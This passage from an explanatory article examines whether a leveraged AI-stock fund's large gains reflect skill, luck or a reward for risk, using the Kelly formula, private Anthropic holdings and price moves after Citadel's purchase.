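where L is leverage, μ is the average yearly return above the interest rate, and σ is the volatility of the shares. Suppose AI shares really will beat the interest rate by 30% a year on average, with a volatility of 60%. Growth is fastest when L is 0.83, so the investor should keep some money in cash. Without borrowing, wealth typically grows by 12% a year more than the interest rate. At twice leverage the figure is −12%. An investor can therefore be right about AI, right that the shares are cheap, and still lose most of their money over time by borrowing one dollar for each of their own.

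### Skill, luck or a reward for risk?

Making 5.5 times one's money in 21 months is weaker evidence that AI shares were too cheap than it seems. If a fund has no skill and its fair expected return is zero, its average outcome is the money it started with. It could still have up to a 1/5.5, or 18%, chance of finishing with 5.5 times that amount by making a bet that usually loses but occasionally pays a great deal.

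Aschenbrenner's success is better evidence than an anonymous winner's because he published his thesis in an essay before he started the fund. However, the essay did not set out a portfolio or say how much to borrow, and the returns depended heavily on both. The fund also took the risk of a crash in AI shares, and July showed how serious that risk was. Part of the fund's gain may have been a normal reward for taking that risk.

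Some of the profit has no bearing on whether public markets are efficient, because it came from shares that ordinary investors could not have bought. At the flotation price, the fund's Anthropic shares, which it first bought privately in early 2025, were worth 14.8 times their cost, according to Freedom Bunker. Aschenbrenner's connections also make it harder to treat his record as a test of public information alone. He is married to the chief of staff of Anthropic's chief executive, though he wrote that they never discuss confidential information about the company.

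Some of the fund's former holdings rose 20% or more on the day Citadel bought them, which may be the clearest sign that they had been mispriced. If they had been cheap mainly because investors expected a desperate seller, their prices should have recovered once the seller was gone. But strong growth in Microsoft's cloud business also lifted AI shares that day, so the sale can't explain the whole rise. Mispricing caused by a few days of forced selling is also different from investors neglecting AI progress for years.

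A fairer test of public evidence would be to buy the fund's disclosed shares on the day each quarterly filing appears, without borrowing, and compare the returns with those of other shares with similar risks. The filings omit too much to reproduce the fund's returns. But they are public, so reliably higher returns from copying them would be evidence against the semi-strong form of the efficient market hypothesis.
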